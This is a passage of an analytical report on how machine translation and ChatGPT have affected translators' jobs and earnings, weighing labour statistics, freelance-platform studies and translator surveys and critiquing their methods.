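They also ran placebo regressions, which they count as further support. A placebo regression repeats the analysis on something the technology could not have affected, such as the number of plumbers, or translator jobs in years before the app existed. If more searches for Google Translate were also associated with fewer plumbers, the searches would probably reflect weak local economies. Placebo tests are good at exposing general problems like this, but less good at exposing one that affects only language work, such as a local cut in spending on court interpreters.

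### What "28,000 fewer jobs" means

In an essay for the foundation Convoco, Frey converts the estimate into a national total. By his estimate, if machine translation had not spread, the US would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs from 2010 to 2023 than it did.

The 28,000 figure is the gap between the number of jobs that existed and an estimate of how many there would have been, not a count of layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, according to the trade news site Slator. Adding 28,000 gives about 106,000, so the occupation was roughly a quarter smaller than it would have been. This is only a rough comparison, because the study used a different survey. Spread over 13 years, the loss is a little over 2,000 jobs a year, and much of it would have affected people who never entered the profession. Some translators may also have lost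 their jobs while others were hired, but a net figure can't show that.

Estimating a national total from a comparison of cities also requires an assumption about losses where MT use was light, because the comparison shows only how much worse the heavy users did. The natural assumption is that an area with no growth in MT use lost nothing, but document translators often work for clients elsewhere. If a New York publisher drops a freelancer who lives in Ohio, the loss appears in Ohio, where MT use may be low, so it is missed or even looks like evidence against displacement. The estimate could also be too high if work that left one city went to translators in another. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 28,000.

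### Searches, small samples and interpreters

In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports objections from Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company wxrks, which published the article and has a commercial interest in the answer. Fairman mainly argues that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, while large companies buy most professional translation through vendors and long-term contracts.

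He is right that searches are a poor measure of what those companies do. They also measure consumer use unevenly, because people who had the app, or a browser that translated pages, no longer needed to search for the service. Searches could therefore level off while use kept growing. If this only adds random error, it pulls the estimate towards zero and the true effect is larger than 0.7. The more serious possibility is that searches track something else about a city that also affects translators, and the study relies on its instrument and placebo tests to rule that out.

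Fairman also argues that agencies rarely advertise jobs, because they already have pools of freelancers. This is a fair criticism of job-advertisement data, but it does little to weaken the employment result if that result comes from a household survey, which covers freelancers as well as employees.

His third objection is that the missing jobs may exist in Brazil, Vietnam or Japan. Some probably do, but a US translator who loses a client to a cheaper colleague abroad has still lost work, and cheap post-editing may be one reason the client could move it. The design also cancels out any shift of work abroad that affected all US cities equally. The results would be misleading only if companies in the cities with the most searches sent more work overseas for reasons unrelated to MT.

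The small number of translators is a weakness of the data. The 78,300 jobs average about 110 per area across 695 areas, but they are spread very unevenly. According to Slator, about a third of the country's salaried interpreters and translators were in California, Texas and Florida in 2024, so many areas have only a few dozen. The American Community Survey reaches roughly 1% of the population a year. In an area with 50 translators, it would find one every two years on average, and measured growth there would mostly reflect who happened to answer. Pooling years and giving large areas more weight both help, but the result then depends heavily on a few dozen big cities.

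The survey also counts interpreters together with translators. Before 2023, machine translation was much better at text than at live speech, so interpreters were probably affected less. If they made up half the occupation and were unaffected, a 0.7-point slowdown for the whole group would mean a 1.4-point slowdown for translators.

Nearly the whole period also came before chatbots, so the study mostly measures the effect of statistical and neural machine translation and can't show what LLMs have done. It does suggest that a tool far worse than today's was enough to slow hiring.

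### Pay and foreign-language skills

The effect on wages was less lasting. According to Mindplex, translators' pay dipped after Google Translate arrived but later recovered as they moved to complex work the software could not do. This fits Autor and Thompson's theory that automating the easier tasks leaves fewer but better-paid jobs.

The Financial Times, using its own data, instead finds a long decline in translators' relative pay from about 2010, and argues that AI has taken the creative part of the job and left the routine part. Both accounts can be true, because translators' pay can recover in dollars while pay elsewhere rises faster. Comparing cities is also a weak way to detect a fall in pay. Translators who sell to clients all over the country compete in one national market, so machine translation could push down rates everywhere without opening a gap between cities.

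Llanos-Paredes and Frey also looked at jobs outside translation that ask for a foreign language, such as bilingual nurse or sales representative. They found that better machine translation reduced demand for all five languages they studied: Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Frey says the analysis drew on millions of job advertisements, which makes it much less vulnerable to small samples than the translator figures. Consumer searches are also a more natural measure for these jobs, since they capture the kind of use a receptionist makes of a translation app when typing in a patient's question.

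The declines were milder in IT and engineering. Frey suggests that advanced technical jobs still need people who can handle complex conversations in another language, though the advertisements don't show the reason. Advertised requirements may also differ from hiring decisions, since an employer that no longer lists Spanish as a requirement may still prefer an applicant who speaks it.

### The earlier case for MT as a complement

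Two years before this research appeared, an OECD paper reached a more optimistic conclusion. *Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023) used online job vacancies to track demand for language professionals from 2015 to 2019 in six mainly English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the UK and the US) and four European countries (France, Germany, Italy and Sweden). It excluded later years to avoid the effects of the pandemic.

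Demand was roughly constant over the period. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques 2023), a summary from Lightcast, which supplied the data, describes how trends differed by country. Job postings grew notably in the US and Canada between 2018 and 2019, fell considerably in the UK between 2016 and 2017 and then held steady, and rose over the whole period in every European country except Sweden.

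The content of the job postings changed more than their number. In the English-speaking countries, the average posting listed 8 skills in 2015 and 12 in 2019, and by 2019 more than 4.5% listed editing or post-editing. The share of European postings that listed core AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6%. The OECD concluded that machine translation had not replaced language professionals in those years, but reported concern that the shift to post-editing might lower their pay.

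In Lightcast's press release *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), the company's economist Layla O'Kane said of translators that "they're using it to get more done". In June 2024, the US radio broadcaster Michigan Public (2024) still reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived".

Constant vacancies are weak evidence that MT complements translators, because a complement raises demand, and demand did not rise much. The study also has no counterfactual. If, for example, online advertisements for all jobs grew by 20% over those years as more employers moved their recruiting online, a constant number for translators would be a relative fall of 17%. Vacancy data may also miss much of the profession, because agencies often give work to freelancers they already know. And vacancies measure hiring, which can hold steady while employment shrinks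 if more people leave.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. To employers, slower job growth looks like hiring at the same rate while demand for translation grows. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's comparison across places is better designed to find an effect, but the OECD study covers ten countries and shows how the work changed.

The US translation industry's revenue fell in real terms between 2012 and 2021, although its nominal growth is sometimes offered as further evidence that translators benefit from MT. Frey cites a rise from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, or 10%, but consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period. Most of the revenue can't have gone to US translators in any case, because some 70,000 people earning around $57,000 each would earn about $4 billion in total.

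### The count since 2023

The number of interpreters and translators in the US is now falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 in 2023, 75,300 in 2024 and 73,900 in 2025, a drop of 5.6% in two years, although it had expected slow growth.

These three numbers don't form a proper time series, because each is the starting point for a new ten-year projection and the Bureau doesn't revise the earlier ones to match. For employees, it relies mainly on a survey of employers that pools about three years of responses, so a sudden fall shows up late and looks smaller than it was. For the self-employed, it uses a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which probably includes only around ten self-employed interpreters and translators at a time.

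Subject to those cautions, the Bureau's breakdown by employer shows where the number of jobs fell. The job numbers below are its totals multiplied by its rounded percentages, so each change could be off by several hundred.

| Where interpreters and translators work | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 | −4,400 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 20,400 | 22,200 | +1,800 |
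| Schools and other education | 14,100 | 11,100 | −3,000 |
| Hospitals | 4,700 | 5,200 | +500 |
| Government | 3,900 | 3,700 | −200 |
| Other | 10,200 | 11,100 | +900 |
| Total | 78,300 | 73,900 | −4,400 |

The number of employees hardly changed, at about 53,000 in both years, and the net fall was entirely among the self-employed. AI would be expected to hurt the self-employed first, but their count is the least reliable in the table. The second-largest fall, in schools, probably has little to do with machine translation, because schools mostly employ interpreters. The sector that includes translation agencies added jobs. The official headcount is therefore consistent with AI displacing freelance translators, but it is far from proof.

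The Financial Times reports a steeper decline, with the number of translators falling markedly in the past five years and their share of all US employment down almost 20% from its peak. A falling share overstates the fall in jobs when total employment is growing. If total employment had grown by 5% since the peak, for example, a 20% lower share would mean 16% fewer translators.

Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the table, because the Financial Times also counts only employees. Most of the drop may have come before 2023. In that case LLMs can't have caused much of it, and the pandemic, which closed courts, schools and conferences, becomes a serious alternative explanation for the decline. It is also possible that the Bureau's pooled survey does not yet reflect recent losses. The Financial Times expects that freelancers have fared worse, and cites a steep fall in translation projects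 on online marketplaces.

### Above the median, below the average

The Financial Times also finds that typical pay for translators is, for the first time, consistently below the average for the whole economy. Yet according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median interpreter or translator earned $60,170 in May 2025, 18% more than the median of $50,980 for all workers.

The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons use different averages. The median is the pay of the person in the middle, while the mean is total pay divided by the number of workers, so a minority of very high earners pulls it up. Few translators earn that much. Their mean pay in 2024 was $64,950, only 8% above their median of $59,940, according to Slator. For all US occupations, the mean was about $67,900, 37% above the median of $49,500. Translators' median pay was therefore 21% above the national median, while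 their mean pay was about 4% below the national mean.

The trend in translators' pay matters more for judging displacement than the choice of benchmark. Their median pay rose by 5% between 2023 and 2024 but by only 0.4% the following year, when the median for all workers rose by 3%. Over the two years, translators' pay roughly kept up with prices. One weak year is little evidence of a trend, but it is consistent with the longer decline in relative pay that the Financial Times reports.

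The official pay figures leave out the self-employed and don't reflect lost hours, so they would miss a good deal of harm even if they were accurate. The Bureau's annual figure is the median hourly wage of $28.93 multiplied by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. If an agency cuts a translator on that wage from 40 hours a week to 20, she still appears as earning $60,170 a year, although she earns half that.

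### Other countries

Official statistics outside the US are less useful for this question. Britain's occupational classification groups translators with authors and writers, and the international classification groups them with interpreters and other linguists, so a fall in translators' jobs might not be visible in either group's total.

*AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Has AI taken translators' jobs?"), by the journalist 樊 (2026), reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, head of a graduate school of translation in Beijing. Citing an industry report, Peng said that the output of China's translation sector shrank in 2025. He said that about 6.87 million people worked in translation and that the number was growing by 0.9% a year. He cautioned that the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the missing revenue may have moved to them.

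That workforce is more than 90 times the American one, though China has only about four times the population, so the Chinese count must include many people for whom translation is only part of the job. Such a broad count would barely change if specialists lost work. Peng's figures on how companies deliver translations are more informative. Companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs with no human translator involved, and about 40% as machine drafts that a person has corrected. If cheaper translation had brought in only enough extra work to offset the faster pace of post-editing, sending 30% of the work to machines alone would leave about 30% fewer hours for people, even if just as many still called themselves translators.

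## Freelance translators' work and earnings after neural translation and ChatGPT

Official statistics are weakest for self-employed translators, the group that seems to have lost the most work. Freelance platforms such as Upwork have far better records of them because every job goes through the site. Economists have used these records to study what happened after Google switched to neural machine translation in 2016 and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The three studies that measure translation separately all found a fall in work or earnings, but its size is less certain. The main estimates for ChatGPT run from 2% fewer contracts for writers to 30% lower earnings for translators, and much of that gap comes from how the researchers handled months when a freelancer had no work.

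### Why platforms show effects early

Clients on freelance platforms can cut back on translation by not posting another job, whereas a company with staff translators has to lay someone off or wait for a resignation. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by economists who studied Upwork, adds that a salaried job combines many tasks, such as meetings, emails and dealing with clients, so software that takes over one of them rarely eliminates the job. A platform job is often a single task, such as translating 2,000 words of Portuguese.

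The records are also unusually complete. For *AI and Freelancers*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2025) could see the title, dates, price and client rating of the jobs each worker had done on the site. Such data let researchers follow one translator month by month and find lost contracts or lower prices that a headcount would not show.

Platform work is only a small part of the translation market, though. In the longer version of their paper, Qiao and colleagues report that translators earned an average of $112 a month from translation on the site and had a translation job there in only 19% of months. For most of them, the platform must have been a side income or one of several sources of clients. A 30% drop from that average is about $34 a month. The percentages in these studies describe changes in platform work, not in a translator's whole income.

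### After Google's switch to neural translation

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2023), in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, treated Google's launch of neural machine translation in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment on a large online labour market. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, they found that clients gave fewer jobs to human translators after the launch. Jobs fell for individual translators as well as across the market, so the decline was not only the result of translators leaving. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, cite the average reduction as 4.81%.

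The loss was larger for texts with analytical elements than for texts with cultural or emotional ones. Translators would presumably lose more work on technical manuals than on poems or advertising slogans. This finding fits the idea that translators keep the jobs that need the most judgement.

It also means some of the easiest work had probably disappeared from the platforms before ChatGPT existed. Studies of ChatGPT compare translators in 2023 with those in 2022, so they leave out any work lost earlier. If neural MT had removed 5% of the work and ChatGPT 30% of what remained, the total loss would be 33.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.70).

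### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Qiao, Rui and Xiong provide the most direct evidence on translators after ChatGPT. They collected the work histories of about 7,000 translators on a platform that serves more than 180 countries and allows freelancers to use ChatGPT. Their data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release because of the holidays and because some clients might have changed their behaviour early.

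The researchers compared translators with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly affect. Because the two groups differ in many ways, the researchers paired translators with designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of jobs before ChatGPT's release, and dropped everyone without a good match. That left 2,276 workers, about half of them translators.

Compared with the designers, translators took on 9.0% fewer translation jobs a month after the release, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7%. The earnings figure needs a step of arithmetic. The regression uses the natural logarithm of earnings, and its result, −0.353, is a difference between logarithms. To turn the difference back into a ratio, raise *e* to that power:

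e^(−0.353) = 0.703, and 1 − 0.703 = 0.297.

Translators earned about 30% less than they would have if their earnings had kept pace with the designers'. The two groups' earnings had not differed significantly in any month before ChatGPT's release, which supports the comparison, although the monthly estimates are noisy. The loss of jobs grew from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in October.

The same method gave the opposite result for web developers. They took on 6.4% more jobs than comparable construction designers, and their earnings rose by 66.5% (e^0.510 = 1.665). Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis for eleven more markets. Business writers lost about as much as translators. Freelancers who interpret or teach languages, whom the platform groups together, took on about 7% fewer jobs, but the fall in their earnings was not statistically significant.

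### How much weight the 30% can bear

The 29.7% fall in earnings is the largest of several estimates for translators from the same data. Allowing each market to have its own trend reduces the fall to 24%. A "synthetic control", which builds the comparison group from a weighted mix of designers, gives 15%. In *AI and Freelancers*, Qiao and colleagues also weighted the workers statistically instead of discarding those without a match, which let them use about 5,800 workers, two and a half times as many. This gave a fall of 12%.

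Matching kept the translators who most resembled designers. They charged about $275 a job, whereas before matching a typical translator charged about $225 and a typical designer about $400. The 30% figure therefore applies to a fairly expensive minority, roughly a fifth of the active translators in the data, and 12% is probably closer to the average.

All these percentages are also hard to interpret because most translators had no translation job in most months, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually add 1 to every value first, and Qiao, Rui and Xiong must have done something similar, because their sample includes the months without work. With 1 added, a month with one $275 job counts as about 5.6 and a month without work as 0. The estimate of −0.353 could therefore come entirely from a fall of about 6 percentage points in the share of months with work (0.353 ÷ 5.6), with no change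 in what translators earned when they worked.

The resulting percentage depends on the unit of currency, even when the translators lose the same months of work. If earnings were measured in cents, a $275 job would count as about 10.2, and the formula would give a fall of 47%. If they were measured in hundreds of dollars, it would give a fall of 8%.

The loss is safer to measure in months of work. A drop of 6 percentage points would be about a third of the working months for a translator who had work in 19% of months, and a fifth for one who had work in 30%. The matched translators were probably busier than average, so their true loss may be nearer a fifth. The weighted estimate implies a loss of only about 2 points, or roughly 12% of working months. A fair reading of the study is that working months fell by between a tenth and a third in less than a year, which is still a large effect.

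The problem with zeros also affects the finding that translators with more past jobs lost more work than less experienced ones. Qiao, Rui and Xiong suggest that ChatGPT had made experience less valuable, or that experienced translators anticipated its effects and left. But adding 1 to the number of jobs before taking the logarithm makes the same proportional loss look bigger for busier translators. If two translators each lose half their work, one going from four jobs a month to two shows a drop of 0.51 on this scale, while one going from an average of 0.4 jobs to 0.2 shows a drop of only 0.15. Some of the gap between experienced and inexperienced translators therefore probably comes from this calculation.

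### The inflection point

Qiao, Rui and Xiong proposed that every occupation has an "inflection point", which would explain why the same chatbot hurt translators and helped web developers. In their account, each improvement in AI brings workers more jobs and profit until AI reaches that point, and reduces both afterwards.

Their model has *n* identical freelancers competing for jobs. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job. A job that would cost the freelancer *c* in time and effort without AI costs only (1 − *a*)*c* with it. But as AI improves, more clients do the work themselves, which lowers *S*(*a*), the highest price that any client would pay. If each extra job on the market lowers the price by *b*, then each freelancer ends up doing

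*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [(*n* + 1)*b*] jobs.

A small improvement in AI saves the freelancer *c* per unit of *a* and lowers *S*. The number of jobs rises as long as the saving is larger than the drop in *S*. Qiao, Rui and Xiong assume that *S* falls slowly at first and then faster and faster, because clients learn from each other and companies build specialised tools, so the drop overtakes the saving exactly once.

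In an invented example, *S* is $100 − 60*a*², *c* is $40, *b* is $1 and four freelancers compete. Without AI, each does 12 jobs. This rises to a peak of 13.3 when AI can do a third of the tasks, returns to 12 at two-thirds, and falls to 8 when AI can do everything. Early gains in work would therefore not show that AI will keep helping freelancers.

The idea matches the earlier point that post-editing can look safe for years and then stop being safe. But the model has a single turning point because of its assumption about *S*, which could be wrong. The last clients to leave may be those who need a named person to take responsibility for a contract or a patient leaflet. In that case *S* would level off, and further improvements in AI could help the remaining translators again. The model also does not identify where the turning point lies in any occupation, as the researchers acknowledge.

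They tested the idea with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, by estimating its effect separately from that of the first release. If the theory is right, no market should lose from the first model and gain from the second, and none did. However, only three of the thirteen markets had lost work after the first release, so only those three could have broken the rule. The researchers also count law among the occupations that crossed the point with GPT-4, but the model's estimated effect on the earnings of freelancers in corporate and contract law was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the translators' loss had already come with the first release.

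### Studies of writers, coders and other freelancers

Several better-known studies cover wider groups of freelancers, but most contain little or no evidence on translators. Hui and colleagues followed 79,322 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023, comparing those who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors won 2% fewer contracts a month and earned 5.2% less than the comparison group. The researchers do not list translation among the affected occupations. If the comparison group includes translators, their inclusion makes the estimated effect too small.

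The 2% figure almost certainly also understates the loss of contracts because freelancers in this sample started a job in only 18% of months, and the researchers used a transformation that compresses small numbers, much as adding 1 and taking logarithms does. They also ran a Poisson regression, which models the expected number of jobs directly and can handle zeros. It gave a coefficient of −0.154, or 14% fewer contracts, with a margin of error from about 4% to 24%. The chance of winning any job in a given month also fell by about a tenth of its previous level.

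*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counts the jobs that clients posted rather than the jobs that freelancers won. It covers nearly 1.4 million posts on a leading global platform between July 2021 and July 2023, grouped by the skills clients asked for. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for "automation-prone" work (writing, software and engineering) fell by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video jobs. Writing fell most, by 30%, followed by software, app and web development (21%) and engineering (10%). Posts also fell more in the kinds of work that people searched for on Google together with the word "ChatGPT".

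Demirci, Hannane and Zhu excluded translation from their study of ChatGPT because tools like Google Translate had already affected it. Their 21% figure is therefore not evidence about translators.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, divided 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023 into 1,083 small markets by the skills required, and compared the markets closest to what language models can do with the rest. Posts fell by 22% and freelancers' bids by 17%, while the average number of bids per job rose by about 15%. If ten people had been bidding for a typical job, a bidder's chance of winning would have fallen from 10% to 8.7%, and there were also fewer jobs to bid for.

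Freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT's release and had bid only in the affected markets earned 11.6% less than those who had bid only in the others. Those who kept doing the same kind of work earned 20.8% less. Some avoided the loss by moving into programming with ChatGPT's help, but these were mainly people who already had top ratings or good earnings. The loss is serious for those affected, since 92% of the freelancers came from developing countries. Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for translators.

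Only one of the large studies of job posts gives figures for translation. Teutloff and colleagues analysed more than 3 million posts on a global platform, from about a year before ChatGPT's release to about a year after. According to the Complexity Science Hub's summary, *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, translation jobs fell by 30% for Western languages and by about 20% for others. Jobs writing "About us" pages fell by 50%. The drop was sharpest for short jobs of one to three weeks.

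Job posts for work that ChatGPT can largely take over fell by about 24% compared with other work, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*. Posts for machine learning and chatbot development rose, so the total number of posts can stay fairly steady while translators lose a quarter of theirs.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Months after ChatGPT's release | Compared with | What fell | Change | Separate figure for translation? |
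|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 10, from January 2023 | Construction designers | Earnings from translation | −12% to −30% | Yes |
| Teutloff and colleagues | About 12 | The trend expected without ChatGPT | Translation posts | −20% to −30% | Yes |
| Hui and colleagues | 5 | Less affected occupations | Writers' contracts | −2%, or −14% with a Poisson model | No |
| Demirci and colleagues | 8 | Data entry, audio and video | Posts for writing and coding | −21% | No, left out |
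| Liu and colleagues | 9 | Least exposed markets | Posts in exposed markets | −22% | No |

With 14% in place of 2%, the studies' estimates are much closer. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted. On the platform that Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied, clients awarded as few as 25% of the jobs they posted, so a drop in posts need not bring an equal drop in contracts. Clients who posted jobs without firm plans to hire may have been the first to try ChatGPT instead. Earnings can fall further than contracts if prices also drop or if better-paid jobs disappear first.

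Estimates also depend on whether they measure individual freelancers or whole markets. According to Hui and colleagues, an early version of the paper by Liu, Xu and colleagues found an average reduction of 3.87%. The headline result in the later version is a 22% fall in posts across whole markets. The figure for the average freelancer can easily be smaller than the one for the market, because many freelancers had little work to lose and some leave and drop out of the data.

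Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied only ChatGPT's first five months, when many clients had barely tried it, and found that the effect was still growing at the end of that period. Translators' clients had been able to use free machine translation since 2006, so those who still paid a person in 2022 had already decided that Google Translate was not good enough. A 20% to 30% fall among these clients is therefore more surprising than the same fall among people buying website copy.

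### Weak points in the comparisons

The comparison group, construction designers, is the most doubtful part of the study by Qiao, Rui and Xiong. Ten of the twelve other markets they examined gained on this group, some by too much for ChatGPT to be the cause. Relative to construction designers, photographers' earnings rose by 177% and marketing strategists' by 249%. Months without work inflate these percentages, but the direction is suspicious too. The simplest explanation is that construction designers had a bad 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. If their earnings fell by 20% for such reasons, the translators' true loss would be 44%, not 30% (0.703 × 0.8 = 0.56).

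Studies disagree about web developers. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that they gained, but Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found 21% fewer posts for software, app and web work, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that demand fell about as much in programming-heavy markets as in other exposed ones. The studies may use different platforms, and the number of posts doesn't measure earnings. Even so, the gain for web developers, which was the reason for proposing an inflection point, looks much less secure than the loss for translators.

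Displaced freelancers who move into the comparison group are a minor concern for the studies that count job posts, because a client's decision to post a job doesn't depend much on who bids for it. Few translators can have become construction designers anyway. Moves from translation into other kinds of work matter more, because Qiao, Rui and Xiong count only translators' earnings from translation, which made up about 65% of the jobs they took. A translator who lost a translation contract and found an editing one would appear to have lost income, even if her total income had stayed the same.

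A client who stops posting translation jobs on a platform may have switched to ChatGPT, hired an agency, or kept the same translator and paid her directly to avoid the platform's fee. Only the first is displacement by AI. But clients had no obvious reason to start taking translation off the platforms just after November 2022, so such moves probably explain little of the sudden drop in posts. The Upwork study has a flaw that would instead understate displacement. Hui, Reshef and Zhou collected profiles in April 2023 and could see only freelancers who still had one, so writers who had given up and closed their accounts are missing.

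Freelance platforms were also doing badly in general around ChatGPT's release, after the pandemic boom in remote work. Average posting levels in Demirci and colleagues' study imply that posts for data entry jobs, which are in their comparison group, fell by roughly 21% after the release, against 39% for writing. Difference-in-differences removes the decline that writing shared with data entry, but a slump that hit language work harder than data entry would still look like an effect of AI. However, if clients also used AI for data entry, the estimated loss for writers would be too small.

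Teutloff and colleagues found that translation work fell most in Western languages. This is the best argument against a general slump as the whole explanation, because AI systems translate best between languages with a lot of training text, and there is no obvious reason why a downturn in clients' budgets would follow that pattern. However, neural MT had also been better in those languages for years, so the gap could partly reflect a decline that was already under way.

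### Since 2023

All five studies of ChatGPT end around 2023, so they measure the effect of GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4, before LLMs overtook the human translations in the WMT contest. They don't show whether the loss continued. The Online Labour Index, which tracks new projects on large freelance platforms, suggests that it did, with new translation projects falling by almost 50% in two years. This is a raw count with no comparison group, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. If other work on the same sites had shrunk by 20%, translation would have fallen by about 38% relative to it (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is still more than the estimates for ChatGPT's first year.

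Newer studies focus more on which freelancers lose. In June 2026, Siddiq and Zhang found that price now matters more, and workers' skills less, in categories of work exposed to AI. This could be a reason, in addition to the arithmetic, that established translators lost more than newcomers. If every bidder can start from a good machine draft, a client has less reason to pay extra for a long record of five-star reviews. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found a similar pattern among writers on Upwork, where freelancers with a "Top Rated" badge lost more than others, although the study's method has the same bias towards busy people.

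Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, instead distinguishes freelancers who sell standard skills from those with complex expertise, who can use AI to become more valuable. The two views are compatible, because a translator can build a long record on a platform from simple jobs, such as 400 product descriptions, and that experience offers very little protection. The 2016 result that work fell more for analytical texts than for cultural ones also suggests that the type of text matters more than career length.

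Among employees, the harm seems to fall on different people than it does among freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that replace labour with AI, cites payroll data showing that employment fell sharply for early-career workers in exposed occupations and stayed broadly stable for experienced ones. An employer has reason to keep a senior person who knows the clients, the products and the house style, and can save money by not hiring a junior. A client on a platform usually gets no such benefit from keeping a translator, since the next job can go to anyone. Translators who work directly for a few regular clients are more like senior employees in this respect, but platform data leave most of them out.

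## What translators and their clients report

Most of the evidence on translators who work for agencies, publishers or a few regular clients comes from surveys and interviews, and from some large employers' statements about their own staff. Because translators choose whether to respond, this evidence is a weak guide to how many people have lost work. It is more useful for understanding how the work has changed, since contract data contain almost nothing about the daily work of post-editing.

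### The Society of Authors survey

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work to it, and 8% said they had used it because a publisher or other client asked them to (European Writers' Council, *SoA Survey UK*, 2024). In the same survey, 43% of translators said generative AI had reduced the value of their income (downthetubes, *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*). So at least 7% reported a loss of income but no loss of work, presumably because their rates fell.

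Only 787 people replied to the survey, including novelists, poets, journalists and illustrators as well as translators, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. That is about 6% of the membership. If 100 of the respondents were translators, the 36% who reported losing work would be 36 people.

Translators who had lost work also had more reason to answer the survey. If they were twice as likely to reply as the others, and *p* is the true share who had lost work, their share among those who replied would be 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which equals 36% when *p* is 22%. If they were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be 16%. The survey could also have undercounted lost work, because translators who had given up and let their membership lapse probably never saw the questions.

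The survey's wording is a separate problem because it required respondents to say why they lost work. A translator can usually see that a publisher has stopped calling, but not what the publisher did instead. "Lost work" also covers anything from one brochure to most of a year's income. The survey is good evidence that translators were already blaming AI for lost work 14 months after ChatGPT's release, but weak evidence of how many were right.

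### Newer surveys

The main regular survey is the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), whose backers include associations of agencies, translators and university programmes (ELIS Research, *European Language Industry Survey 2025*, 2025). *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) summarises two editions. The 919 freelancers who answered in 2024 reported, for the first time, an overall decline in both prices and work. Of the 654 who answered in 2025, fewer than half thought freelance translation was a viable long-term career, 23% were considering leaving, and 57% said they earned enough from it.

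France, Italy and Hungary supplied 40% of the 2025 respondents, so the results are not a true European average. The number of freelance respondents also fell by 29% in a year. If some of those missing had left the profession, the remaining sample would look better off than the original group.

The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026 recruited respondents through an open online call to any language professional, company, student or trainer, according to the European Commission's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025). *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), published by the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a British professional body, quotes the survey's conclusions that translators and agencies are moving from producing translations to offering a wider range of language services, unevenly and with widespread concern.

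The most detailed recent survey is *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026). In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of the province's professional association to take part. About 500 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. Of the 197 who answered a question about whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI translation tools, 29% said yes, 18% were undecided and 53% said no. In a French survey from 2022, only 9% were considering a career change. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

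When asked how they felt about the use of AI in their profession, 44% of the Quebec translators had mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Nearly four in five respondents had more than ten years' experience, so these are mostly the views of established translators.

Girletti and Lefer surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland, asking whether they were satisfied with their income and letting the dissatisfied explain why in their own words. Of the roughly 106 dissatisfied translators, 38 mentioned low or falling income. Another common complaint was a decline in work, mentioned by 21 (about one in five), most of whom attributed it to AI. Because they raised the decline unprompted, their answers are more convincing than a yes to a question that already names AI.

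Some surveys are more positive. In a 2024 survey of 600 people, mostly freelancers, that Girletti and Lefer cite, about 70% said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and 35.5% reported less work. But the 70% includes people whose rates stayed the same and so fell after inflation. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, van Laar and colleagues, 2025) reports survey replies from 381 members of a UK translators' institute. Their working lives scored moderately well, and better than those of British academics on most measures, but poorly on control over work and career sustainability. *How Are You Feeling About 2026* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports a poll in which 42% of linguists were pessimistic about their prospects for the year, and the rest were optimistic or neutral.

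The respondents to all these surveys selected themselves, a weakness that a bigger sample would not fix. For *The State of Machine Translation Post-Editing (MTPE) in 2025* (2025), the agency GTS Translation sent questions to 3,300 freelancers, got 212 replies and stated a margin of error of 6.68%. That figure does not account for self-selection, because the formula for a margin of error assumes that respondents were picked at random.

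Self-selected answers are more useful for comparing people within one survey, if the groups being compared had similar reasons to reply. They can also show how a change happens, because even an atypical translator knows what an agency used to pay her and what it pays now.

### Post-editing from the translator's side

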